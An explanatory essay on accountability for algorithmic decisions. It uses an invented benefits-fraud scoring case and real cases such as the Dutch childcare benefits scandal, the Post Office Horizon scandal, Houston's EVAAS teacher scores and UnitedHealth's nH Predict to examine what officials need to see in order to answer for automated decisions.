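# Crystal-box accountability: making AI decisions visible to the people who answer for them

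## What does it mean for an AI decision to be visible to the person who answers for it?

Crystal-box accountability is the idea that whoever must answer for an artificial intelligence (AI) system's decision should be able to see how the system reached it. This accountable party may be a hospital, a company or an official who signs a letter. Under the more familiar black-box accountability, a court or regulator assigns liability by looking at what went in, what came out and who suffered, without opening the system. The choice matters because public bodies and firms now use AI systems in decisions about credit, policing, jobs and welfare, often without staff who can inspect them. *Experiential AI* (2019) describes what usually happens when someone challenges an automated decision. An employee tells them that this is what the computer says, but has no insight into the algorithm either.

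In an invented case, a benefits officer at a public agency opens a claimant's file and finds a fraud risk of 80%, from a model the agency bought from a software vendor. The file also shows that the claimant filed a form late and changed address twice. The agency treats any score above 50% as grounds for stopping payment, so the officer signs the decision and the payments stop. A few days later, the claimant writes to ask why.

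The officer can truthfully report that the score was 80%, that the threshold was 50% and that she signed, but she can't explain why the score was 80% and not 30%. She has no way of knowing whether the late form and the two moves, which look like the obvious reasons, raised the score at all, or whether it was mostly due to something else in the claimant's data. If she gave them as the reasons in her reply, she would be guessing, even if she happened to be right.

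### The actor and the forum

Political writers use "accountability" for almost anything good about government, which is why Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His own definition is narrow, and much of the later work on AI starts from it. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

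Bovens requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" in order to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still secure redress. In the benefits case, a tribunal that can question the officer and restore the payment is a forum. A leaflet about how the agency fights fraud is not an account in this sense, however frank it is, because it is written for nobody in particular and nobody can question it.

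In large organisations, so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, illustrates it with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into the flight. The inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, test engineers and project managers, many of whom could have exposed the fault, and no single person or team answered for it. To deal with this problem, a forum can treat the organisation as one actor, start at the top and pass blame down the chain of command, or judge each official on their own actions. It can also make every member answer for the whole organisation, though Bovens thinks this suits few bodies other than small ones such as cabinets.

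At least four parties were involved in the benefits decision. The vendor is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the agency is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system.

| Accountable party | Answers to | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer | Her manager; a tribunal, if the claimant appeals | Signing this decision |
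| Manager | The head of the agency | How the team uses the scores, and when officers may depart from them |
| Agency (deployer) | The claimant, the courts, auditors, and parliament through the minister | Buying the model, setting the 50% threshold, and each payment that it stops |
| Vendor (provider) | The agency, under the contract; regulators, where the law gives them the power | How the model works, and how well |

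The manager is listed in the table as an actor but is also the officer's forum. Middle managers normally hold both roles in Bovens's scheme. The table has no row for the model because the rest of the argument needs an actor who can be asked for reasons and suffer for bad ones. Some philosophers call AI systems accountable on the ground that people can "sanction" a system by modifying or deleting it, but Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, places the responsibility with the humans who build, buy and use the system. How to divide the responsibility among those humans is less settled. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, describe it as an open research question whether the official, the agency or the vendor should be accountable.

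The forums also expect different accounts. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Agent accountability is the account of delegated work that an employee owes an employer, judged against the terms of the job. Forensic accountability is what anyone owes to a person they may have wronged, even without a contract. The officer's manager will ask whether she followed the procedure, while the claimant will ask who stopped the money and whether they were right to. Because the officer followed the procedure, she can satisfy her manager completely and still have nothing to tell the claimant. Lechterman sees the same split in disputes over the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its decisions affect.

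### Visible to whom?

To make a model transparent, the agency must decide who will see how it works. It could open the model to the public, for instance by describing it on a website. It could open the model only to a forum, as when a tribunal orders the vendor to disclose the workings in a closed hearing. Or it could open the model to the actor, so that the officer sees what produced the 80% before she signs.

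Most discussion of transparency concerns the public and the forum. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite of accountability because it may give forums information, but he adds that transparency alone is not enough, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. His definition of accountability has seven elements, and the actor's knowledge of its own conduct is not one of them. He had little reason to include it for the officials he had in mind. A minister may conceal what she did, or have to ask her department, but somebody there can usually reconstruct the reasons. When a bought-in model supplies part of the reasoning, the department may no longer have anyone who can do this.

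Crystal-box accountability makes explicit an older idea, that nobody can give a true account of what they cannot see. Lechterman gives two conditions for any accountability relationship: the parties must agree on who owes an account of what to whom, and the one who owes the account must be able to provide it. He adds that an AI system that is not accountable to its designers and operators "cannot be realistically accountable to anyone else". Busuioc makes a similar point about public bodies, which have legal duties to give reasons. A public body that buys an algorithm whose workings the seller keeps secret gives up its ability to perform those duties and to oversee the tool.

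*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) questions whether black-box models make accountability impossible, or even create a new kind of problem, since many arrangements that don't involve computers raise the same difficulties. An official who relies on a laboratory report cannot retrace the chemistry, but we still expect her to answer for relying on it.

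The objection is right about part of the officer's account. When a person makes a decision with a model's help, Busuioc separates the stage in which the model arrives at its output from the stage in which the person acts on it. The officer can give a full and honest account of her own stage, including how she compared the score with the threshold and whether she read the rest of the file. That may be enough for a tribunal that wants to know only whether she behaved reasonably, provided that someone has shown that the scores can be relied on. It isn't enough for a claimant who wants to know why the money stopped, because the reason lies in the model's stage. The strong form of the crystal-box claim therefore holds only where the actor owes reasons for the outcome as well as for her own conduct, as officials who stop somebody's income commonly do.

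### The name

The phrase "crystal-box accountability" (sometimes "cristal-box") is rare and has no settled source or agreed definition. "Glass box" and "white box" are more common. Software testers have long used "white box" to describe testing with the program's internals in view, as opposed to black-box testing, which relies only on inputs and outputs. In public administration, Rystrøm and colleagues sort AI systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic.

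Those terms describe a system, whereas crystal-box accountability describes an arrangement between a system and a person. If the vendor's model were a short list of rules, it would be a glass box, but if the vendor refused to show the list to the agency, the officer would be no better off than with the most complex neural network. Seeing how a system works also doesn't guarantee that it is sound. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a plainly written rule that declines benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule may still discriminate against women who took maternity leave, but everyone can read it and so has a chance to notice the problem.

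### Four words that are easy to confuse

AI guidelines use the terms "transparency", "interpretability", "explainability" and "accountability" loosely. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) reviews a large number of these guidelines to work out what each term requires. Part of the confusion comes from ordinary English. The Alan Turing Institute points out that "transparent" can describe an object that one can see through or a process that is open to inspection and free from secrets.

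Williams and colleagues reserve the term "transparency" for cases where people can readily find out that an automated system is in use and how it operates, including its code and data. A benefits agency is transparent in this sense if it announces that it scores claims for fraud, names the vendor and lists the kinds of data it uses, even if nobody understands the model. Even publishing the source code may do little to show whether the process is fair, because reading code is often a poor way to find out.

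Interpretability concerns whether a person can follow the model's own calculation from input to result. If the fraud model were a table of points, with so many for a late form and so many for each change of address, the officer could add them up herself. Williams and colleagues consider models most interpretable when they have few factors and each factor always pushes the result in the same direction. How few depends partly on how much people can take in. Brian D'Alessandro, a data scientist at the software company SparkBeyond, told TechTarget that most people can understand a rule with five or six factors and start to struggle beyond that.

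An explanation is an account of a particular output, such as "Your late form and your two moves took the score over the threshold." The officer would read this directly from the points table, but with a closed model, a separate method has to compute it afterwards, which makes it a post-hoc explanation. It then matters whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did. Busuioc warns that such methods can rely on different variables from the ones the model used. The sentence in the claimant's letter would be the same whether or not it was faithful.

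Accountability begins when the claimant takes that letter to the tribunal, which asks the officer to defend it, and the agency has to pay if she can't. If the claimant had nowhere to appeal, an agency could publish a model that was easy to understand and still escape accountability. Williams and colleagues stress that transparency also depends on accountability, because a demand for transparency can't be enforced unless somebody can call an organisation to account for being opaque.

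### Why the officer cannot see in

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in such programs: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of the models. All three may keep the officer from understanding where the 80% came from.

A vendor may deliberately keep its model secret, regarding it as a trade secret and refusing to show it to the agency, let alone the claimant. Even the simplest models can be withheld this way. Busuioc notes that the law often protects the vendor, since the US Freedom of Information Act and the European Union's data protection rules both make exceptions for trade secrets.

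Even if the vendor agrees to share the code, the officer probably can't read it, because her expertise is in benefits law. Vendors build these tools with technical experts and sell them to people with other expertise, often in departments that can't afford to hire anyone who could explain them. Busuioc expects such an office to take the score at face value, so the score enters the decision as evidence that no one is able to correct.

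Complexity is the hardest barrier to remove, because it prevents even experts from understanding a decision. A deep neural network passes data through many layers of simple units, and each layer builds new features from those of the layer before. In Busuioc's example of a network that learns to recognise cats, early layers respond to edges and diagonal lines, and later layers respond to combinations of these. When researchers turn the intermediate features into pictures, people often can't recognise what they show. Large models can have thousands of features and millions of weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, and an engineer could print them all out and still not know why the model made a particular decision.

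What the agency can do therefore depends on which obstacle the officer faces. It can deal with secrecy by refusing to sign a contract that forbids it to inspect the model, and with lack of skill by training its staff or hiring someone who can read the model. If the obstacle is complexity, even both steps would leave the officer unable to tell the claimant why the score was 80%, and quite possibly the people who built the model couldn't explain it either.

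## What happens when people must answer for decisions they cannot see into?

The benefits officer is invented, but many real people have had to defend, or suffer the consequences of, computer results they could not check. They include officials at the Dutch tax authority, people who ran British post offices, schoolteachers in Houston and, if the claims in a pending lawsuit are true, clinical staff at an American health insurer.

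### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For several years, the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess parents' claims for childcare benefit. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) reports that the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt or broke apart, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims challenged the system, officials said they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. Some reportedly justified a decision by saying it was made "because the algorithm said so".

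According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application a risk score, and an official reviewed the riskiest ones by hand without any information about what had raised the score. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who could see this might have objected, or would at least have known that a high score was poor evidence against the parent.

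Seeing into the model would not have prevented the whole scandal. The authority read the law to mean that a parent who made a small paperwork mistake could have to repay a full year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. People made that rule, and anyone could read it. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary committee's damning report. Ministers therefore faced consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but families did not learn from the resignation why the model had selected them.

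### Horizon and the postmasters

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It involved no AI. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, were liable for losses in their accounts. Whenever Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the loss as real and expected the sub-postmaster to answer for it.

Other people held most of the evidence that could have cleared a postmaster. The Post Office's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, an internal briefing on a 2019 High Court ruling, describes what each party could see. Branch staff could look up their transaction logs, but at first only for 42 days and later for 60. A postmaster could print out her transactions, but a single day's printout from a busy branch would have been as long as a courtroom. Only Fujitsu's audit data showed which keys someone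 had pressed in the branch, and requests for it had to come from the Post Office. A postmaster who thought a figure was wrong couldn't record on Horizon that she disputed it, and had to phone a helpline.

Fujitsu could also change a branch's data remotely without telling the postmaster. During the litigation, its witnesses first denied in writing that this was possible in the original version of Horizon. They admitted it only after a former employee, Richard Roll, testified that he had done it. The judge thought Fujitsu had probably used these powers about once a day over the life of the system. He couldn't be more exact because Fujitsu kept no logs of such access before 2009, and from then until 2015 it recorded only when users logged on and off.

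The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched that it could show losses that didn't exist. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters had complained almost from the start. The MP for one of them, Mrs Stubbs, obtained a promise of a full investigation. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, the judge observed that this investigation seemed to have consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

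Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses, all on the basis of Horizon's figures. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, sees a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

The Post Office lost in court in 2019. The judge held that it owed postmasters a duty of good faith, which includes transparency and cooperation, and he removed contract terms he considered unfair, according to the Post Office's *Summary of the Common Issues Judgment*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026.

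Accountability is coming more slowly for the people who ran and defended the system. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police have interviewed under caution 12 of the 15 suspects they are focusing on. The inquiry has published one of its six volumes, and the others will contain the detailed evidence on who knew what. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them and had begun sending warning letters to those he expects to criticise.

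### Houston's teacher scores

Teachers in Houston could lose their jobs because of their scores from EVAAS, a statistical system the school district used to rate them. The system, made by the software company SAS, estimates a teacher's effect on pupils from the growth in the pupils' test scores. SAS treated the software as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a teacher's score.

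The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court allowed one of its claims to go to trial. The US Constitution guarantees many public employees a fair procedure before the government takes away their jobs, and the union argued that no procedure is fair if the teacher can't check the score she is contesting. The district conceded that it didn't verify or audit the scores it received. Correcting a mistake would also have been awkward because the model calculated the scores together, so changing one teacher's score could alter others'.

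The court didn't find that the scores were wrong, and it rejected the union's separate argument that using them at all was irrational. It also didn't order SAS to publish its code, because the judge thought that if secret algorithms made fair dismissals impossible, the remedy was to overturn the dismissal policy and keep the trade secrets protected. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as nobody could verify them.

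### nH Predict and the 1% target

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The American insurer UnitedHealth used it, through its subsidiary naviHealth, for Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans get their public health insurance. UnitedHealth described it as a "care-support tool". But Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, recounts how the news site STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the program's predictions. If the target applied to each patient, a forecast of 20 days would have left the staff less than five hours' discretion either way.

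The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care that patients' policies covered. It also alleges that patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but that fewer than one in 500 appealed, which would leave almost all denials unreviewed. Patients with the clearest cases may have been the most likely to appeal, so we can't assume that the other denials were wrong as often. Still, a manager who saw both figures had good reason to look further. Cofone also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using the system.

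In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, but the case had not reached trial as of August 2026. The surviving claims rest on the plans' terms, under which clinical staff and physicians make the coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases.

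In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, employees' performance records and documents about its internal AI review board. Law360 reported that the company must disclose records showing whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. In July the plaintiffs asked for the executors of William Hull's estate to take his place as a plaintiff (*Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026). In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth was too late to raise a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

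### Who deserves the blame, and who gets it

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that ignorance can excuse, and most modern accounts of responsibility include a knowledge condition. On this view, a benefits officer who stops a claimant's payments because of a mistaken score may be excused if they did not know the score was wrong.

1. A person is to blame for a bad outcome only if she knew that her act would cause it or might well do so, or if she could reasonably have found out.
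2. The officer didn't know that the score was wrong, or that it might well be.
3. She couldn't reasonably have found out, because she had no means of checking it.
4. She is therefore not to blame for stopping the payments.

The argument is a weaker excuse than it seems, because its second premise may be false. The officer may have known that many scores were wrong, even if she did not know that this one was. If so, she knew that stopping the payments might well be a mistake, and her ignorance about this claimant is a poor excuse. How far she is to blame then depends largely on whether she could have asked a colleague, delayed the decision or refused to sign.

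In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias extended this reasoning to everyone involved. He was writing about machines that keep learning in use, so their behaviour depends on experience as well as on their programming. The manufacturer of such a machine can't predict what it will do, and the operator can't control it closely enough to prevent harm. Matthias thought it unfair to hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor control, so in some cases nobody could fairly be made to answer for the harm. Society could avoid this gap by giving up these machines, but he didn't consider that realistic.

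In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the system and the reputation of those who built it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed only whether the system had signaled a valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was shut, but it had stuck open. Elish drew her idea from the histories of accidents, not from experiments on how people assign blame.

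Matthias's and Elish's claims can both be true of the same accident. Matthias's is about who deserves blame and Elish's is about who gets it, so the person nearest the accident may be blamed even if nobody deserves to be.

The postmasters fit Elish's description very well. They used Horizon every day, had almost no control over it, and took the blame for its errors while the Post Office kept defending Horizon's reliability. The Dutch families and the Houston teachers also suffered from results they couldn't check, but an authority applied the system to them and they didn't operate it. At UnitedHealth, Elish would expect the clinical staff to be blamed, since the plans promised that clinicians would decide, but so far the patients are suing the companies.

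Matthias's gap is harder to find in these cases because in each, somebody could have discovered the problem. This is only weak evidence that such gaps are rare, because courts and public inquiries mostly take up cases in which someone seems to be at fault. If a carefully tested model harms one person for a reason nobody could have anticipated, an inquiry is unlikely.

### Choosing a system that nobody can check

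One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. If a manager lets a system decide people's income, knowing she won't be able to check its results, she can't later use that as an excuse. Holly Smith gave the general form of this reply in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). Her example is a doctor who harms a premature baby with too much oxygen because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but his ignorance is his own fault.

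Michael Zimmerman objected in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that this only moves the problem back a step. He argued that the doctor is to blame for his ignorance only if it resulted from something he did knowing it was wrong. By that standard, few people who buy an opaque system are blameworthy, because most think they are buying something useful. But the standard also excuses nearly all carelessness, including that of a manager who never wondered whether the scores were right. The law of negligence sets a stricter standard, which is what a reasonable person in her position would have noticed.

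Choosing an opaque system is not always wrong. Chesterman points out in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem* that medicines can reach the market on the basis of clinical trials, even if it is unclear how they work. He considers legal decisions different because they require an individual assessment and their legitimacy depends partly on how someone reached them. On this view, a buyer is at fault if she has no good evidence that the system works, or if she uses it where she owes people reasons.

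The reply applies best to Houston, where the district tied dismissals to scores that it never verified and that teachers could not verify. It also applies to the Dutch authority, but not to its officials, who had no say in what the authority put on their screens. Horizon is different because the Post Office's fault was in how it treated the complaints. Buying accounting software was reasonable, and the Post Office could get the audit data from Fujitsu whenever it wanted. At UnitedHealth, if the reports are right, the target did more damage than the forecast, because clinicians could still have answered for their decisions if they had been free to disregard the forecast.

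Someone who suspects the truth and avoids finding out is guilty of more than carelessness. Lawyers call this wilful ignorance, or wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The Court regarded such a person as hardly different from one who knows.

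A Post Office manager who suspected a bug and told staff not to request the audit data would meet that test, but one who simply trusted Fujitsu would not. The inquiry's finding that employees knew or should have known covers both, and its first volume doesn't sort individuals into the two groups. By law, the inquiry can't rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

### Complexity, secrecy and questions nobody asked

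Chesterman argues that most opacity is nothing new for the law. A court can order a company to disclose a secret system, and it can call an expert to explain a complicated one. He thinks a new problem arises only with some machine learning systems, which even their programmers can't explain. Surprisingly, that kind of opacity had little to do with the four cases.

| Case | Was the system too complex to explain? | What did someone withhold? | What did managers fail to ask? |
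|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Possibly, since the model learned from data | The inputs and the reasons for a score, from officials | Whether nationality belonged in the model |
| Horizon | No | Audit data, known bugs and remote changes, from postmasters | Whether Horizon had caused the shortfall |
| Houston | No, an expert with full access could have checked it | The source code and calculations, from teachers and the district | Whether the scores were correct |
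| nH Predict | Not yet established | How the program worked, from patients | Why so many appeals succeeded, if the lawsuit is right |

Cofone goes further and says that nH Predict "wasn't too complex to evaluate", because nobody needs the source code to count denials and successful appeals. That is true of the program's overall record, and the figures might have exposed the problem years earlier. But a particular patient couldn't have learned from them why the program gave her 14 days and not 30. In the Dutch case, too, it might have been difficult to explain how the model weighed one parent's data, but the authority could still have shown its officials the data and the list of factors.

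## What does each accountable person need to see, and what may be kept from them?

The Dutch officials who reviewed risky applications by hand needed to know, before they decided, that nationality was one of the model's factors. They didn't need its source code. A postmaster disputing a shortfall needed the record of what someone had typed in her branch and what Fujitsu had changed from outside. A demand for "transparency" covers both kinds of information and many others, so an organisation can easily meet it without giving anyone the information they lacked.

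### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a computer system is opaque only relative to a particular person. He takes his definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". An element might be a step in the calculation, and it is relevant if the person could use it to explain the result. A model's weights may be relevant to an engineer, but a claimant couldn't use them to explain the result, so knowing them would leave the system as opaque to her as before.

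Zednik's example is a bank's system for scoring loan applicants. The teller who types in the data asks *what* the system takes in and gives out, for instance whether a date of birth starts with the year. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant asks *why*, and so does a regulator who suspects that the system treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Past applicants, whose records were used to train the system, may want to know which of their data it holds. Normally only the people who build and repair the system ask *how* it gets from the data to the score, or *where* in the hardware it does so.

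In this scheme, a why-question asks which features of the world the system is responding to. Zednik illustrates it with a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The network sorted the pictures correctly, but it did so by the weather, because the pictures showed the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

Zednik concludes that many people can get their answers by "looking out" at the world, without looking inside the system. This is a problem for the crystal-box idea taken literally, but a smaller one than it seems, because someone still has to discover that the network is responding to clouds. One of the methods he describes for this works backwards through the network's weights and activity. In that case, the commander can do without the weights because an engineer has examined them.

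*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules the system uses to turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is an understanding of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run of the program, on a particular machine with particular data.

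A person can have any of these without the others. The vendor might truthfully tell the agency that the model adds up weighted factors, even though the code that adds them has a bug. Cosmologists who ran the same calculation through two standard software packages found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Or the code might be correct, but a clerk might have mistyped the claimant's date of birth. Creel gives the example of a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the computer and corrupt the data of a sound program.

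In machine learning, "the algorithm" can mean either the procedure used to train a model or the procedure the model learns. A vendor that says it uses a neural network trained on past fraud cases has described only the training procedure.

The claimant's letter is about one run of the system, so the officer has to start with the data that went into that run. The postmasters lacked run transparency too.

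### What each person needs in the benefits case

Zednik's questions and Creel's distinctions make it possible to say fairly exactly what each person in the benefits example is missing.

| Person | Question to answer | Information needed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer | Why does this claimant's file justify stopping her payments? | The data the model used about her; the factors that moved the score most; how often such scores are wrong; the kinds of claim the model handles badly | Before she signs |
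| Manager | Do officers use the scores sensibly, and depart from them when they should? | How often each officer departs from the score; how appeals turn out; how long officers have for each file | Every month, and whenever appeals start to succeed more often |
| Agency head | Why use this model with this threshold, and who suffers from its mistakes? | Independent tests on the agency's own claimants; wrongly stopped payments and missed frauds at several thresholds, for different groups; the vendor's terms on inspection | Before buying, and before any change to the model or threshold |
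| Vendor's engineer | How did the model get from this data to 80%, and how can we repair a fault? | Code, weights, training data, test results and the record of the run | Before each release, and as soon as the agency reports a problem |
| Auditor or judge | Are the others' accounts true, and was the decision lawful? | Any of the above on demand, and the chance to test the model | For an auditor, before and during use; for a judge, when a case arrives |

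The auditor and the judge are forums, so they don't have to account for the decision, but they need the material behind other people's accounts to test them. The claimant doesn't answer for the decision either, so she has no row in the table. What she learns from the agency's letter depends on what the officer could see.

Very little in the manager's row concerns the model. She could collect most of it without the vendor's help, including appeal figures like those in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

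The agency head's evidence is not enough for the officer. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, point out that a figure such as 95% accuracy reveals little about how a system handled any individual case. It can also mislead about the cases as a whole. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the model flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest claimants. It is right about 95% of people, but it has flagged 180 fraudsters and 490 honest people, so nearly three in four of the people whose payments are stopped did nothing wrong. An agency head who saw only the accuracy figure might well buy the model, but an officer who also saw how many of the flagged people were honest would have reason to doubt that "80%" on her screen meant four chances in five.

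### Five tests

Any information that an agency offers an accountable person has to pass five tests. An account in Bovens's sense has to answer the forum's question and be true, so the information must be relevant to that question and faithful to what the system did. The accountable person must also be able to understand it, because the forum can ask follow-up questions. If she is to answer for the decision as well as describe it, the information must reach her while she can still act on it, and her employer must leave her free to change the decision.

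If the vendor gives the officer the model's source code and all its weights, it can honestly call the model open. The disclosure is completely faithful because it is the system itself, but she can't read it and learns nothing she could put in a letter. A short programming course wouldn't help much, because, as Creel insists, reading code is different from understanding how it produces the result. Reed and colleagues think the law should ask whether the person entitled to an explanation can understand it. If she can't, the system is a black box for her purposes, even if another developer could follow every line.

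Relevance is hard to judge because the most important fact may lie outside the model. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Michele Loi and Matthias Spielkamp imagine a public official who uses software to rank job applicants. Nobody has trained her properly, so she doesn't know that the software is unreliable for the post she is filling. She explains, truthfully, that she was short of time and that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate way to rank the applicants. Loi and Spielkamp hold that no reasonable person should be satisfied with these reasons, and that punishing her wouldn't make the process accountable. She needed to know when not to use the software, and a list of the factors behind every ranking might not have told her.

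An explanation can be faithful without being complete. If the fraud model uses 300 items of data and the officer's screen names four, the screen may still be faithful enough, provided the other 296 hardly moved the score. It isn't if the designers left out nationality because they thought staff would object to it. A fair test is whether seeing anything left out would have changed what the officer did. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that whoever builds a simplified picture of a model can clarify some parts and hide others. Even an honest designer may have to choose between the picture that is easiest to follow and the one that best matches the model.

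Suppose next that the vendor sends a full and accurate report on the 80% score, but only a month after the payments stopped. The report may serve the tribunal well, as long as somebody stored the inputs and the model version. It comes too late for the officer, who has already signed, and for the claimant, who needed the payments for rent. Reed and colleagues observe that experts can often explain a result after the event, but that explaining in advance how a system will behave is harder. If so, the judge has an easier task than the agency head who must decide whether to buy the model.

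Finally, the officer may get everything in her row of the table, in plain words and in good time, and still be no better able to correct a mistake. She might see that the model has confused the claimant with somebody else of the same name, but the software stops payments automatically at 50%, or her manager counts every departure from the score against her. In one respect the information leaves her worse off, because she can no longer plead ignorance. She doesn't need the authority to overrule the model herself, as long as she can keep the payments going and pass the file to someone who has that authority.

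Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object more generally to transparency as an ideal. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), they criticise the habit of assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it, and they ask whether opening a black box would ever be enough. Pamuk takes from them the point that transparency can achieve little against the powerful if citizens have no way to punish officials. The tests of understanding and power reflect much of this criticism. But an agency could pass all five tests for its officer and still run a scheme that nobody should run. An officer who can see why a score is 80% can correct a mistaken identity, but she can't correct a minister's decision to look for fraud mainly among the poor.

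### Should the public see, or auditors, or each according to their role?

Loi and Spielkamp argue that an agency can be publicly accountable by opening its systems either to the public or to auditors who act on the public's behalf.

The usual arguments for the direct route are that publicity may deter misconduct, let outside experts find mistakes and help people choose whether to use a system. Loi and Spielkamp accept that the evidence for these benefits may be poor, and that claimants rarely have another agency to choose from. They rely more on a democratic argument, that citizens are entitled to an account even if publishing it improves nothing. Suppose the head of a software company has sounder principles than the government and builds them into software that a public agency uses. People do better than they would have under the government's own specifications, but those who govern them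 no longer answer to them.

Auditors can satisfy the same entitlement if they have a legal right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and if a body such as a court can punish a refusal. The auditors must also answer to the public. Loi and Spielkamp examined 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector and found much attention to documentation, testing and risk assessment. These practices are good, but they provide accountability only when an outsider can demand the results. Their model is financial auditing, which they admit often fails, "sometimes spectacularly".

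Herrera and Calderón (2025) argue in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* that pursuing full transparency is a mistake. They separate accidental opacity, which comes from bad interfaces, missing documents or institutional secrecy, from the opacity of models too complex for even experts to follow. They think an institution should first remove the accidental kind, then limit how people use what remains obscure and rely on audits, ethics boards and certification to earn the public's trust. Each person would get an explanation suited to their role, so developers would receive technical detail and the people affected would receive reasons they can challenge.

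In one example, a welfare agency rejects applicants automatically without telling them why. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no means of appeal. The agency starts to give specific reasons, cite the rules and offer an appeal process, but the system stays as complex as before. In another example, a hospital uses a model that nobody can interpret to help find abnormalities in chest X-rays. The hospital restricts the model's use, documents each diagnosis and lets patients consult a human expert.

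This programme is practical and comes closest to what the officer needs. But the welfare example skips the hardest step, which is finding the reasons for the rejections. The agency could state them whenever it chose if it was following written rules. If the rejections came from a model that even experts can't follow, better wording wouldn't uncover the reasons.

Herrera and Calderón compare trust in AI to trust in vaccines, which most people accept without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison works for the X-ray model, because doctors can check its diagnoses against what later happens to patients. It is harder to apply to stopped benefits, because stopping them is a legal decision, and Chesterman distinguishes legal decisions from medicines. An institution also has to deserve trust, and the Post Office did not deserve the trust British courts placed in it for years.

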